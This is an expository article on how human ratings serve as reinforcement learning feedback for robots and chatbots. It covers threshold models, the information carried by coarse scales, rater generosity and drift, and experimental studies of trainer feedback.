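# Human Ratings as Training Feedback: Coarse Scales, Generous Raters and Drift over Time

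## How a rating becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn partly from scores that people give them. The scores are usually on a short, fixed scale, such as a thumb up or down, one to five stars, or a row of buttons from "very bad" to "very good". Each score carries little information, people tend to score high, and the meaning of a score can change as people get used to the system. These three problems affect what the system learns, along with what people meant to teach it.

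A person watches a household robot put a cup in a cupboard, or reads a chatbot's answer, and presses 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. This person is the rater, who may be a paid annotator, someone who trains robots or an ordinary user of a product. The robot or chatbot is the learner. Its behaviour follows from a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each thing it could do next in its current situation. It learns from the 4 only if the rating changes those probabilities, which usually happens in one of two ways.

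### From the button to the policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy so that the learner collects more reward over time. The reward is a number the learner receives after it acts, and the most direct way to use the 4 is as that reward. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes two versions of this approach. In one, the trainer's feedback F is added to a reward R that the environment already supplies, such as a point for reaching the goal, so the learner works with R′ = R + F. In the other, the human feedback is the only reward. Delay complicates both versions, because the rater presses the button after the action and the 4 might refer to the last movement of the arm or to the whole trip to the cupboard.

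Whether a 4 makes the robot more likely to repeat an action depends on the ratings it usually gets. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, before they update the policy. If the robot's recent ratings average 3.2, a 4 counts as +0.8 and the update makes the action more likely. If they average 4.3, the same 4 counts as −0.3 and the update makes the action less likely. Without a baseline, the simplest methods would make an action more likely even after a 1, because 1 is a positive number, though by less than after a 5. Over enough trials the better-rated actions still become the most likely, but learning is slower and more erratic.

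The longer route uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the rating or preference a person would give. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show people one short segment of behaviour at a time and ask them to choose one of a few ratings. They train the reward model on these ratings, then train the learner on the reward model's predictions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same sequence, from feedback to reward model to policy, for a household robot and a text generator. A learner may need far more rewards than any person has the patience to give, and a reward model can supply them by scoring behaviour that nobody has watched.

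When ratings are used to train a reward model, a single 4 is one data point among thousands, so a rating entered by mistake usually has little effect. But the model will learn a habit that all the raters share, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes it from the task, and will apply it to every new behaviour it scores.

### The threshold model

To interpret a rating of 4 as evidence, we need to explain why the rater chose 4 rather than 3. Statisticians and psychologists use the ordered probit model as a standard explanation.

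Suppose the behaviour has a true quality q, by whatever standard the trainer cares about. The rater perceives q + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Along the same line of quality lie the rater's thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄ on a five-point scale. Each threshold is the perceived quality at which the rater moves from one category to the next, and the rating is the category whose thresholds enclose the perceived quality. The probability of rating k is then

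P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − q)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − q)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Category 1 has no lower threshold and category 5 no upper one, so τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ plus infinity.

If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, σ is 1, and the robot's handling of the cup has quality 0.5, the chance of a 4 is Φ(1) − Φ(0) = 0.841 − 0.500 = 0.341. The middle column below gives the chances of the other ratings. The last column repeats the calculation for a rater whose thresholds are all one unit lower.

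| Rating | Thresholds −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | Thresholds −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Average | 3.48 | 4.32 |

Thresholds can also be calculated from ratings. As Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, if 10% of all ratings are 1s, the lowest threshold is −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the next threshold is −0.67, because 25% of the distribution lies below it. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the other quantities together. Beyond questionnaires, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same formula to ratings of language-model outputs, and *POLAR* (2022), a framework for robots that learn from people, uses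 thresholds plus noise to model the labels people give to a robot's actions.

### Coarseness, generosity and drift

The fewer thresholds a scale has, the coarser it is. A five-point scale has four thresholds and a thumb scale has one. With the thresholds in the middle column, behaviours of quality 0.6 and 1.4 both get a 4 even when there is no noise. If a rater gives a thumbs up to anything above zero, a barely adequate delivery of the cup and a perfect one get the same reward.

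A generous rater sets the thresholds low compared with a stated standard. In the last column, for example, the same handling of the same cup now earns a 5 half the time. Lower thresholds put more behaviours in the top category, the ceiling, which has no upper threshold and so doesn't distinguish good from superb.

The stated standard is essential to this definition. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on these models, note that the data cannot determine both the thresholds and the average level of quality. In the table, for example, raising the robot's quality from 0.5 to 1.5 without moving the thresholds gives exactly the probabilities in the last column. A run of 5s may therefore come from generous raters or from an excellent robot, and telling which requires evidence other than the ratings, such as a count of broken cups.

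Drift happens when the thresholds move over time, so behaviour of the same quality gets a different rating in March than it got in January. Ratings fall when the thresholds rise and climb when they sink. As an example of climbing ratings, researchers from the German economics institute ZEW and Stanford University report in ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* that stars went up over the years in more than five million online shop reviews, while quality, as they judged it from the review texts, stayed the same. They needed the texts because ratings alone can't show whether quality or the thresholds changed. With an AI system, the cleaner check is to have people rate a frozen reference, an unchanged behaviour or model, again in each period.

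All three differ from random noise, which is σ in the formula. Noise has no consistent direction, so averaging ratings reduces it. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) puts the reliability of a single human rating of a language model's response at 0.49 to 0.55, meaning that roughly half of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. The averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, four raters with an individual reliability of 0.5 have a combined reliability of 0.8. Averaging does not correct thresholds that are too low for all raters, or that fall for all raters at once, so the result is more precise but still wrong.

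Raters also differ from one another in their thresholds, and perhaps in their idea of quality. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) allows these differences to be roughly separated from noise. Annotators judged how similar two language-model responses were on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reversed order. Each annotator's second rating was always within one point of the first. Two different annotators came within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons for overall similarity and 84% for similarity of form. Being within one point is a lenient test, since two people rating at random would pass it 52% of the time, but the gap suggests that people disagree with one another more than their own ratings vary.

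Disagreement between raters harms a learner least when raters are assigned to behaviours at random, because it then acts like extra noise. If one strict rater scores all the kitchen tasks and one lenient rater scores all the laundry, the robot will appear to be better at laundry.

### Whether a 4 is a number

The direct way to use a rating of 4 is to treat it as a number and average it with other ratings. This assumes that every step up the scale covers the same distance in quality, but the scale guarantees only the order of its categories. Syiem and Velloso point out that one could relabel the categories 1 to 5 as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information.

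In the threshold model, steps are equal only if the thresholds are evenly spaced, and nothing makes a rater space them evenly. Syiem and Velloso imagine users who move easily from 3 to 4 but save the 5 for something exceptional, which makes the step from 4 to 5 longer. Product reviews suggest the opposite. Kovács (2024), in *Five Is the Brightest Star. But by how Much?*, used a deep-learning model to estimate from the text of Amazon and Yelp reviews how much the writers had valued what they reviewed. The estimates for 4 and 5 stars were close together, as were those for 1 and 2, while 3 stars was further from both 2 and 4. An online experiment gave the same pattern. It is not known whether people who rate robots or chatbots space their categories as shoppers do, but equal spacing looks like a poor default assumption.

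The numbers used to code ratings can change what a learner learns, even when the raters give the same ratings. Suppose one way of answering always gets a 4, and a riskier way gets a 5 half the time and a 3 otherwise. If the ratings are coded 1 to 5, both ways average 4. If they are coded 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the risky way averages 24 and the steady way 16. If the codes imitate the review pattern, say 1, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 5, the steady way averages 4.5 and the risky way 4.

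Averages can put two systems in the wrong order. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) demonstrated such inversions, along with false alarms and missed effects, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, and found that averaging over several ordinal measurements does not fix them. In the threshold model, using the thresholds in the middle column, a steady robot with an average quality of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in perceived quality gets an average rating of 4.32. A more erratic robot with an average quality of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2 gets only 4.13, because its failures lower its average but its best work cannot earn more than a 5 to offset them.

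People who analyse ratings have argued for most of a century about whether to treat ordinal data as numeric. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article with ordinal data had done so. In a sample of 2024 papers on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 statistical tests did the same, including some tests reputed to avoid it. They report wide agreement that a single item should not be treated as a number, but continuing dispute about sums and averages of several items, on which they take no position. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), on automated evaluation of text, repeats the standard objection to averages but still expects them to be useful in practice.

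The threshold model's unit of quality comes from the assumed shape of the noise, so "1.8 is better than 1.5" depends on that assumption too. A cautious statistician can decline to assign numbers to the ratings, but reinforcement learning adds rewards up and compares them with an average, so somebody has to choose the numbers. Using a reward model at least allows the spacing to be estimated from the ratings, as some of the algorithms for rating categories do.

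### Where people rate and where they compare

People still often use ratings to evaluate AI systems. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators scored each model-written turn on a five-point scale for content, a three-point scale for style and a two-point scale for whether the reply was reasonable at all. The researchers considered pairwise comparisons for reasonableness, but people in a pilot study struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), evaluators rate their agreement with statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

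Most human feedback for training language models comes from pairwise comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two responses without scoring either. Metz and colleagues remark that the practice is so widespread that people often take "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons. Comparisons are popular partly because people believe they are more reliable; *POLAR*, for example, assumes that category labels are noisier than preferences. However, a comparison cannot show that both responses were bad.

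Thresholds still matter, because many comparisons now carry a grade. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human feedback, record how much better one response is than the other on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have turned such grades into numbers by hand. The developers of the language model Llama 2 tried 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", which again assumes equal steps between grades. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds from the data.

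## How much information a coarse scale carries

A thumbs rating picks one of two categories, and a five-star rating picks one of five. Information theory measures such choices in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among K equally likely categories carries log₂ K bits, which is the most that a rating on a K-category scale can carry. The limit is 1 bit for thumbs, 2.32 for five stars, 2.81 for seven points and 3.46 for a scale from 0 to 10. Real ratings carry less, because people use some categories much more than others and because the same person doesn't always give the same behaviour the same rating.

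### From the upper limit to the real figure

Entropy accounts for the uneven use of categories. If pₖ is the share of ratings that fall in category k, the entropy of the ratings is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If 90% of a chatbot's answers get a thumbs up, each thumbs up carries only 0.15 bits of information. A thumbs down carries 3.32 bits, but only one answer in ten gets one, so the average is 0.47 bits per rating, less than half the 1-bit maximum for a two-point scale. A five-star scale also carries less information when most ratings are high. If 60% of ratings are 5s, 20% are 4s, 10% are 3s, and 2s and 1s make up 5% each, the entropy is 1.67 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.32.

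Entropy measures all the variation in the ratings, including variation unrelated to quality. In the threshold model's first example, a robot's handling of a cup had a quality of 0.5 but could get any rating from 1 to 5, depending on the rater's noise. Those ratings have an entropy of 2.0 bits, all of it from noise, because the quality never changed.

Mutual information removes this part. It is the entropy of the ratings minus the entropy that remains once the quality Q is known:

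I(Q; R) = H(R) − H(R | Q)

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers and the rater's noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold for a thumbs up is at the average quality. Thumbs up and thumbs down are then equally common, so a rating has one bit of entropy. Of that bit, 0.72 bits remain when the quality of the answer is known, so the rating carries 0.28 bits of information about quality.

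Even if this rater could report her perception to any number of decimal places, one report would carry only ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits, so one of her five-star ratings cannot carry more than that, whatever the scale's theoretical limit. Adding a second rater helps about as much as using a finer scale. Two thumbs-up-or-down ratings from people with the same threshold and independent noise carry 0.48 bits together, and three carry 0.63. The example is not extreme, since it gives an exact report a reliability of 0.5, about what *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* found for single human ratings of a language model's responses.

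### How much of an exact reading survives

Bits measure the information in a single rating. A trainer with many ratings of the same behaviour usually wants to estimate its average quality, so statisticians ask how many coarse ratings it takes to estimate that average as precisely as a given number of exact readings would.

Suppose n raters watch a behaviour of quality q and perceive it with noise of standard deviation σ, as in the threshold model. If they could report their perceptions exactly, the average of their reports would have variance σ²/n. With only thumbs up or down, the trainer sees just the share p of raters who approve. In the best case, the threshold lies at q and half of the raters approve.

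The share p has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is 1/(4n) when p is one half. A small increase in quality raises p at a rate of 1/(σ√(2π)), the height of the normal curve at its centre. To turn an error in p into an error in q, we divide the variance by the square of this rate:

(1/(4n)) × 2πσ² = (π/2) × σ²/n

An estimate made from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has π/2, or about 1.57, times the variance of one made from the same number of exact ratings. Each thumbs rating therefore carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in an exact rating, so it takes about 157 of them to match 100 exact ratings.

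This estimate works only because the raters are noisy. Noiseless raters with a threshold of 0 would all approve of both a behaviour of quality 0.6 and one of quality 1.4. When σ is 1, 73% approve of the first and 92% of the second, so enough ratings will show which is better.

For more than two categories, the numbers come from engineering research on quantizers, devices that replace a continuous signal with one of a few fixed levels, much as a rater replaces an impression with a number of stars. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, looked for the ranges and levels that minimize the average squared error. In the best design, every boundary lies halfway between the two levels beside it, and every level is the average of the signal within its range. Max solved the two-level case exactly and used a computer for the others.

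If a signal is normally distributed with variance 1, a coarse scale keeps a share of it equal to 1 minus Max's error. When the noise is normal, this is also the share of information kept when estimating an average from grouped readings. Cox (1957) asked how to group observations to keep the most information. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, later showed that Cox's problem and several others all amount to finding the step function that best fits a smooth curve.

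In the table, limits and entropies are in bits. The last column, calculated from Max's boundaries, gives the chance that two behaviours drawn at random get the same rating.

| Categories | Upper limit | Entropy with the best thresholds | Information kept | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 81% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 92% | 23% |
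| 7 | 2.81 | 2.65 | 96% | 17% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.13 | 98% | 12% |

Adding a third category recovers almost half of the information lost by a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale, while going from seven categories to ten increases the share of information kept by two percentage points. Max explains that the loss shrinks so quickly because, once there are many levels, doubling their number cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

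Ties matter when a trainer wants to know which of two behaviours is better, because tied ratings don't show it. In *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, Agresti (1976) studied how grouping values into categories weakens a test of whether two quantities are related, and found that the loss of efficiency closely followed the share of tied pairs.

All these percentages assume well-placed thresholds. Equal spacing does little harm if the steps have the right width. Max also calculated the best equally spaced quantizers, and five equal steps keep 91.8% of the information, compared with 92.0% for the best unequal steps. Misplacing the whole scale loses much more information. A single threshold keeps 64% when it is set at the behaviour's quality, 44% when it is one standard deviation away, and 13% when it is two away.

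### What people do with more categories

The calculation also assumes that people can use extra categories as consistently as a quantizer does. If a rater can't tell a 7 from an 8, having both adds no information. Psychologists have disagreed for a century about where this limit lies, and Preston and Colman (2000) review the dispute in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can distinguish about seven levels of a simple stimulus, give or take two, which suggests that a longer scale adds little. In 1960 W. R. Garner put the best number above 20. A. W. Bendig found in 1953 and 1954 that reliability hardly changed between three and nine categories and fell at eleven. In 1971 Matell and Jacoby compared scales with 2 to 19 categories and concluded that two might be enough.

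Preston and Colman then ran their own study. They asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven different scales. Ten of the scales had 2 to 11 categories, and on the other, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. Each person used the scales in a random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again.

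The table gives the results for seven of the eleven scales. The second column shows how closely a person's answers on the two occasions agreed. The third gives the correlation between the five ratings taken together and a separate overall rating of the shop or restaurant from 0 to 100. The last gives participants' ratings, also from 0 to 100, of how well the scale let them express their feelings.

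| Categories | Test–retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | Let people express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

Reliability peaked at 0.94 with eight and nine categories. It was significantly higher with six to ten categories than with two, and significantly lower with 101 categories than with eight or nine. The correlations with the overall rating followed a similar pattern but did not differ significantly from one another. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten categories in general, and allow for five or even three when people are short of time.

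On these measures the two-point scale did better than one might expect from the 64% figure. This is probably partly because participants answered five yes/no questions, which together give a total with six possible values instead of two. A chatbot user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down gives only one such answer. The study may slightly favour long scales, though, because the overall rating used as the standard had the same 0 to 100 format as the longest scale.

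Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, similarly recommend at least four categories and find little gain beyond seven. They warn that offering more options than people can tell apart may add error.

There has been less of this research on computer-generated text, which is closer to what a chatbot's raters see. In *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow (2011) ran six experiments comparing scales that have separate categories with continuous ones on validity, reliability, stability, sensitivity and whether one kind could replace the other. They concluded that continuous scales work for judging language and have distinct advantages. In the threshold model, a continuous scale can recover only the 4% that a well-used seven-point scale loses. A larger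 advantage would suggest that raters were not using the separate categories well, for instance because they put most of their judgments into two or three of them.

### Thumbs against a scale from 0 to 10

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared binary ratings of a robot with ratings on a longer scale, then trained the robot on the results. Designers of interactive learning systems had mostly used binary feedback because they expected people to be inconsistent on a longer scale.

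The robot's task was to move its gripper to a green button and press it. Yu and colleagues recorded six attempts by a partly trained robot, three of them successful, and cut the recordings into 100 three-second clips, each showing one movement. They recruited 90 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. After the hundredth clip, the same 100 clips played again without announcement. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

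On average, workers using the binary scale gave a clip exactly the same rating both times in 76.3% of cases, compared with 25.2% for workers using the eleven-point scale. Counting ratings within one point of each other as agreement raises the eleven-point figure to 58.2%. Allowing a two-point difference raises it to 77.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the binary result.

Two random answers on a scale from 0 to 10 lie within two points of each other 40% of the time, while two random presses of a binary button match 50% of the time. Counting a 5 and a 7 as the same answer therefore doesn't by itself explain why the longer scale catches up, though real workers don't spread their answers evenly, so the true chance rates are probably higher. Exact agreement is also a poor measure of information because it treats a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from "good" to "bad", even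 though the first keeps most of the worker's judgment and the second reverses it.

The 76.3% also allows a rough estimate of how much information a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries. Suppose each worker has a settled opinion of every clip, uses both buttons equally often and presses the wrong one at random at a constant rate. That rate would then be about 14%, and each rating would carry about 0.42 bits of information about the worker's opinion instead of 1. The robot's task was about as simple as such tasks get, so ratings of harder material may well carry less.

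Some of the inconsistency came from workers becoming more or less favourable overall. Yu and colleagues counted a worker as having shifted if their average rating on the long scale changed by more than 0.5 between the two rounds, or if their share of "good" verdicts on the binary scale changed by more than 0.05. By this count, 48 workers became more favourable, 26 became less favourable and 16 stayed the same. The binary criterion is loose, since random mismatches at the observed rate would push about a quarter of workers past it. A stricter statistical test still found significant changes for 15 of the 45 workers on the binary scale and 27 of the 45 on the long scale.

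Among workers who used the binary scale, the average worker's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others. Among workers who used the longer scale, the figure was 84%. The second group may not have disagreed more about the robot, because a longer scale makes such differences easier to detect.

Yu and colleagues next asked which kind of feedback better matched the quantities that three learning algorithms try to estimate. TAMER uses the feedback as a reward, COACH treats it as a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and Policy Shaping treats it as a sign of whether the action was correct. The two scales did not differ significantly for any of the three. With 45 workers in each group, the comparison could have missed a small difference, but the result does not support the idea that feedback from 0 to 10 is too noisy to use.

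### Rescaling each rater's numbers

A learner still has to decide whether a 6 is praise or criticism, because it is the highest score some raters give and the lowest that others give. Yu and colleagues propose a method, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), that infers this from the rater's own scores. It assumes that the scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the rater likes and one for behaviour the rater dislikes.

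STEADY splits the first 20 ratings into a positive group, made up of those above the average, and a negative group with the rest. It then tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the two groups further apart. It measures this separation with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If a new rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY usually also swaps the lowest rating in the positive group with the highest in the negative group, which reduces the overlap.

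Each rating then gets a weight, which is above 1 if the rating is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and below 1 if it is closer. The learner receives the weight with a plus sign for the positive group and a minus sign for the negative one, so a strong rating changes the policy more than a mild one.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues trained 225 copies of the robot's policy with TAMER. Each copy learned from one worker's ratings, supplied in one of five forms. They ran each policy ten times on the real robot and scored it with a reward that could range from −50 to 14. The table shows how far each alternative fell behind STEADY on average.

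| Form of the feedback | Points behind STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 4.22 |
| 0 to 10, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| 0 to 10, positive if above 5 | 4.99 |
| 0 to 10, positive if above the average of the last 20 ratings | 6.07 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Ratings from 0 to 10 did slightly worse than good-or-bad verdicts when the learner used them directly or split them into good and bad at 5. The longer scale's extra information helped only after STEADY had inferred what each worker's numbers meant.

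The experiment does not show whether the gain came from better plus and minus signs or from the weights. It also covers only one easy task and about half an hour of rating per worker. STEADY depends on the rater having seen both good and bad behaviour. If all of the first 20 clips are good, the method will still put the lower-rated ones in the negative group and teach the robot to avoid the behaviour they show. The longer scale barely slowed workers down. They took 29 minutes and 22 seconds on average with two buttons and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with eleven.

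### What one rating of a whole answer leaves out

The workers in this experiment judged every movement separately. Most people who rate an AI system judge something longer, such as a complete answer or a finished task, so a single rating has to cover many decisions. The robot's six attempts averaged about 17 movements each. Identifying the one mistaken movement among 17 takes log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. Even a noiseless rating from 0 to 10 carries less than that, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries less than a quarter of it.

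A learner can still find the bad movement by comparing many attempts. If attempts that include a certain movement get lower ratings on average, that movement is probably at fault. But the other movements also affect each rating, so the learner needs many more ratings than it would if people judged each step. Yu and colleagues got up to 100 bits of binary feedback from each worker in each round by using 100 clips, where one verdict on each attempt would have given at most 6. However, raters had to spend about nine seconds on each three-second clip.

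An overall rating also doesn't show why the rater chose it. A chatbot's answer may get a 3 because it contains an error, is too long or has a cold tone. If the long answers in the training data also contain the most errors, neither more ratings nor a finer scale will show whether people disliked the length or the errors, and the chatbot may learn to be brief without becoming more accurate. Preston and Colman could distinguish slow restaurants from dirty ones only because their questionnaire had separate questions about promptness and cleanliness.

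## Why people rate generously

People who train an AI system usually praise it more than they criticise it, even when it is doing badly. Some of this praise is generous, but some is deserved. A trainer who ignores mistakes will also give mostly praise. Some studies separate these cases much better than others because they have a better independent measure of the behaviour's quality.

### Praise for learners that perform badly

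In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a video game called *Sophie's Kitchen*. Players sent the robot rewards by dragging the mouse up to make a green box for a positive reward, or down to make a red box for a negative one. The size of the box set the strength of the reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the average player, 69.8% of rewards were positive.

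Some of this praise was deserved, because the robot improved with practice and all but one of the players succeeded in teaching it the task. To see whether improvement explained the result, Thomaz and colleagues looked at the first quarter of each session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Most players were already giving more positive rewards than negative ones. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 16 of the 18 players did so.

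Still, the timing shows only that the robot was generally bad at baking when players praised it, not that any particular action was wrong. The robot had between two and seven actions to choose from at each step, so even a random choice would sometimes be right. A player who waited for right actions could give mostly praise without overrating anything.

Knox and Stone found an even more consistent pattern in the records of 46 people from two earlier experiments. Twenty-seven had taught a learner to play Tetris, and 19 had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. For 45 of the 46, the total positive reward outweighed the total negative reward. The two totals were equal for the other trainer, who had taught the car.

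Tetris offers a better standard than timing because the game has a score. A player stacks falling blocks and clears a line by filling it. Eight of the trainers had learners that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and many of those learners averaged less than one. All eight still gave more praise than criticism.

These eight trainers are the best evidence here that people praise bad behaviour, but the evidence is not conclusive. The number of lines measures a whole game, but the trainers judged each move. Their praise may also have partly caused the poor play, because a learner rewarded for bad moves will make more of them.

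### Trainers who ignore mistakes

All these figures count only the rewards that people sent. Sophie's players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and 69.8% of those were positive, which comes to roughly 54 positive and 23 negative rewards for every 100 actions. If players sent no more than one reward per action, they left about 23 actions unrated. If they disapproved of those 23, they approved of only slightly more than half of the robot's actions.

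Some trainers use silence in this way. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared at one of the field's four edges every two seconds, and the correct action was always to run towards that edge. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions by how often people responded to correct and incorrect actions. In their first two studies, with 105 trainers, people responded to most correct actions in 218 of 227 sessions, but to most mistakes in only 99. The most common pattern, in 125 sessions, was to reward the dog often and rarely punish it, which one participant explained by saying, "I tried to Reward only."

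Suppose a trainer of this kind rewards 90% of correct actions, punishes 10% of mistakes, and never rewards a mistake or punishes a correct action. If the learner gets three out of four actions wrong, it will receive an average of 22.5 rewards and 7.5 punishments per 100 actions. Three quarters of the feedback is therefore positive, even though most of the actions were wrong.

The 69.8% from *Sophie's Kitchen* could therefore come from people who judged the robot accurately but seldom punished it. The same is possible for the Tetris trainers, since Knox and Stone's totals also leave out silences. This imbalance is easier to correct than a rater's low thresholds. A learner that detects the trainer's habit can treat silence as mild criticism, but it has no such clue when a trainer praises a bad move.

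Some people reward without punishing because they believe praise teaches better, as several of Sophie's players said in interviews. Loftin and colleagues note that dog trainers have learned to prefer rewards because punishment has more unintended side effects. In their first study, people with some experience of training dogs tended to use rewards alone, while people with none tended to use both rewards and punishment. The researchers recruited some participants from dog-training communities, including a Facebook group about positive reinforcement, so using rewards alone is probably less common among people in general than it was in the study's 125 sessions.

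A third study supports this suspicion. Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with 211 workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned $0.25 for taking part and another $0.25 if the learner got more than 90% of its actions right. Frequent reward with rare punishment accounted for 11% of sessions, down from 55% in the first two studies. In most of the other sessions, people both rewarded and punished. Since the participants and the payment changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop, but people evidently don't always hold back criticism when they train a machine.

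### Encouragement and politeness

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players treated the robot as a social being that needed encouragement, and perhaps felt bad about punishing it. If so, people should be kinder to a learner that looks alive than to one that doesn't. Loftin and colleagues tested something close to this in their third study by changing the picture on the screen while keeping the task the same. One group trained both a dog and a robot, in random order, a second group trained a snake, and a third trained a plain arrow.

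| Appearance of the learner | Sessions | Frequent reward and punishment | Frequent reward, rare punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 178 | 85% | 14% |
| Robot | 213 | 88% | 10% |
| Snake | 76 | 84% | 9% |
| Arrow | 52 | 83% | 12% |

People were almost as willing to punish the dog as the arrow. This counts against encouragement as a major cause, at least for simple pictures in a short paid task. It also counts against politeness, if that means reluctance to hurt the learner's feelings. People might instead be polite to the researchers who built the learner, and changing the picture would not reveal that. The classification also depends only on how often people responded to right and wrong actions, so it could miss a trainer who praised the dog for a mistake out of kindness.

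Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, studied how a physical robot's appearance affects the feedback people give it. An iPad on the robot's head showed either a cute face, with large, low-set eyes like a baby's, or a plain face, with small eyes placed higher up. Fourteen people watched four recordings with each face, in which the robot tried to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. They could press a key at any time to give positive or negative feedback.

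Participants gave the cute face an average of 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.79. They gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

That p-value also comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.12. The published figures imply that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two ratios is roughly −0.3 to 2.2. The data are therefore compatible both with people being slightly kinder to the plain robot and with cuteness more than doubling the ratio. If the true difference is as large as in the pilot, a study would need about 40 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

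Even a significant result would leave the cause uncertain. Several participants said the plain robot was unsettling or had a blank stare, so its face may have made them rate more harshly, rather than the cute robot's face making them more generous.

The pilot did have a baseline, because each participant saw two successes and two failures with each face. Someone who judged every recording only by its outcome, and responded equally often to each, would give as many positive responses as negative ones. Both averages are above that. But a fair rater might also praise a good grasp or a sensible approach during an attempt that ends in failure.

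Averaging ratios also makes a group look more generous than it is. Suppose one person gives three positive responses for every negative one, and another does the reverse. Their ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, even though together they give as many negative responses as positive ones if they respond equally often. The 1.71 for the plain robot could therefore come from a group with no overall bias.

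Some participants encouraged the robot, whichever of the two faces it had, and one remarked that it "is trying his best". But neither study shows that encouragement accounts for much of the praise.

### What a low rating costs

Organisational psychologists have studied generous ratings for much longer, because managers routinely rate their employees. In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would be more lenient when a rating affected someone's pay or promotion than when it was for research or training. About half of the later studies supported this prediction.

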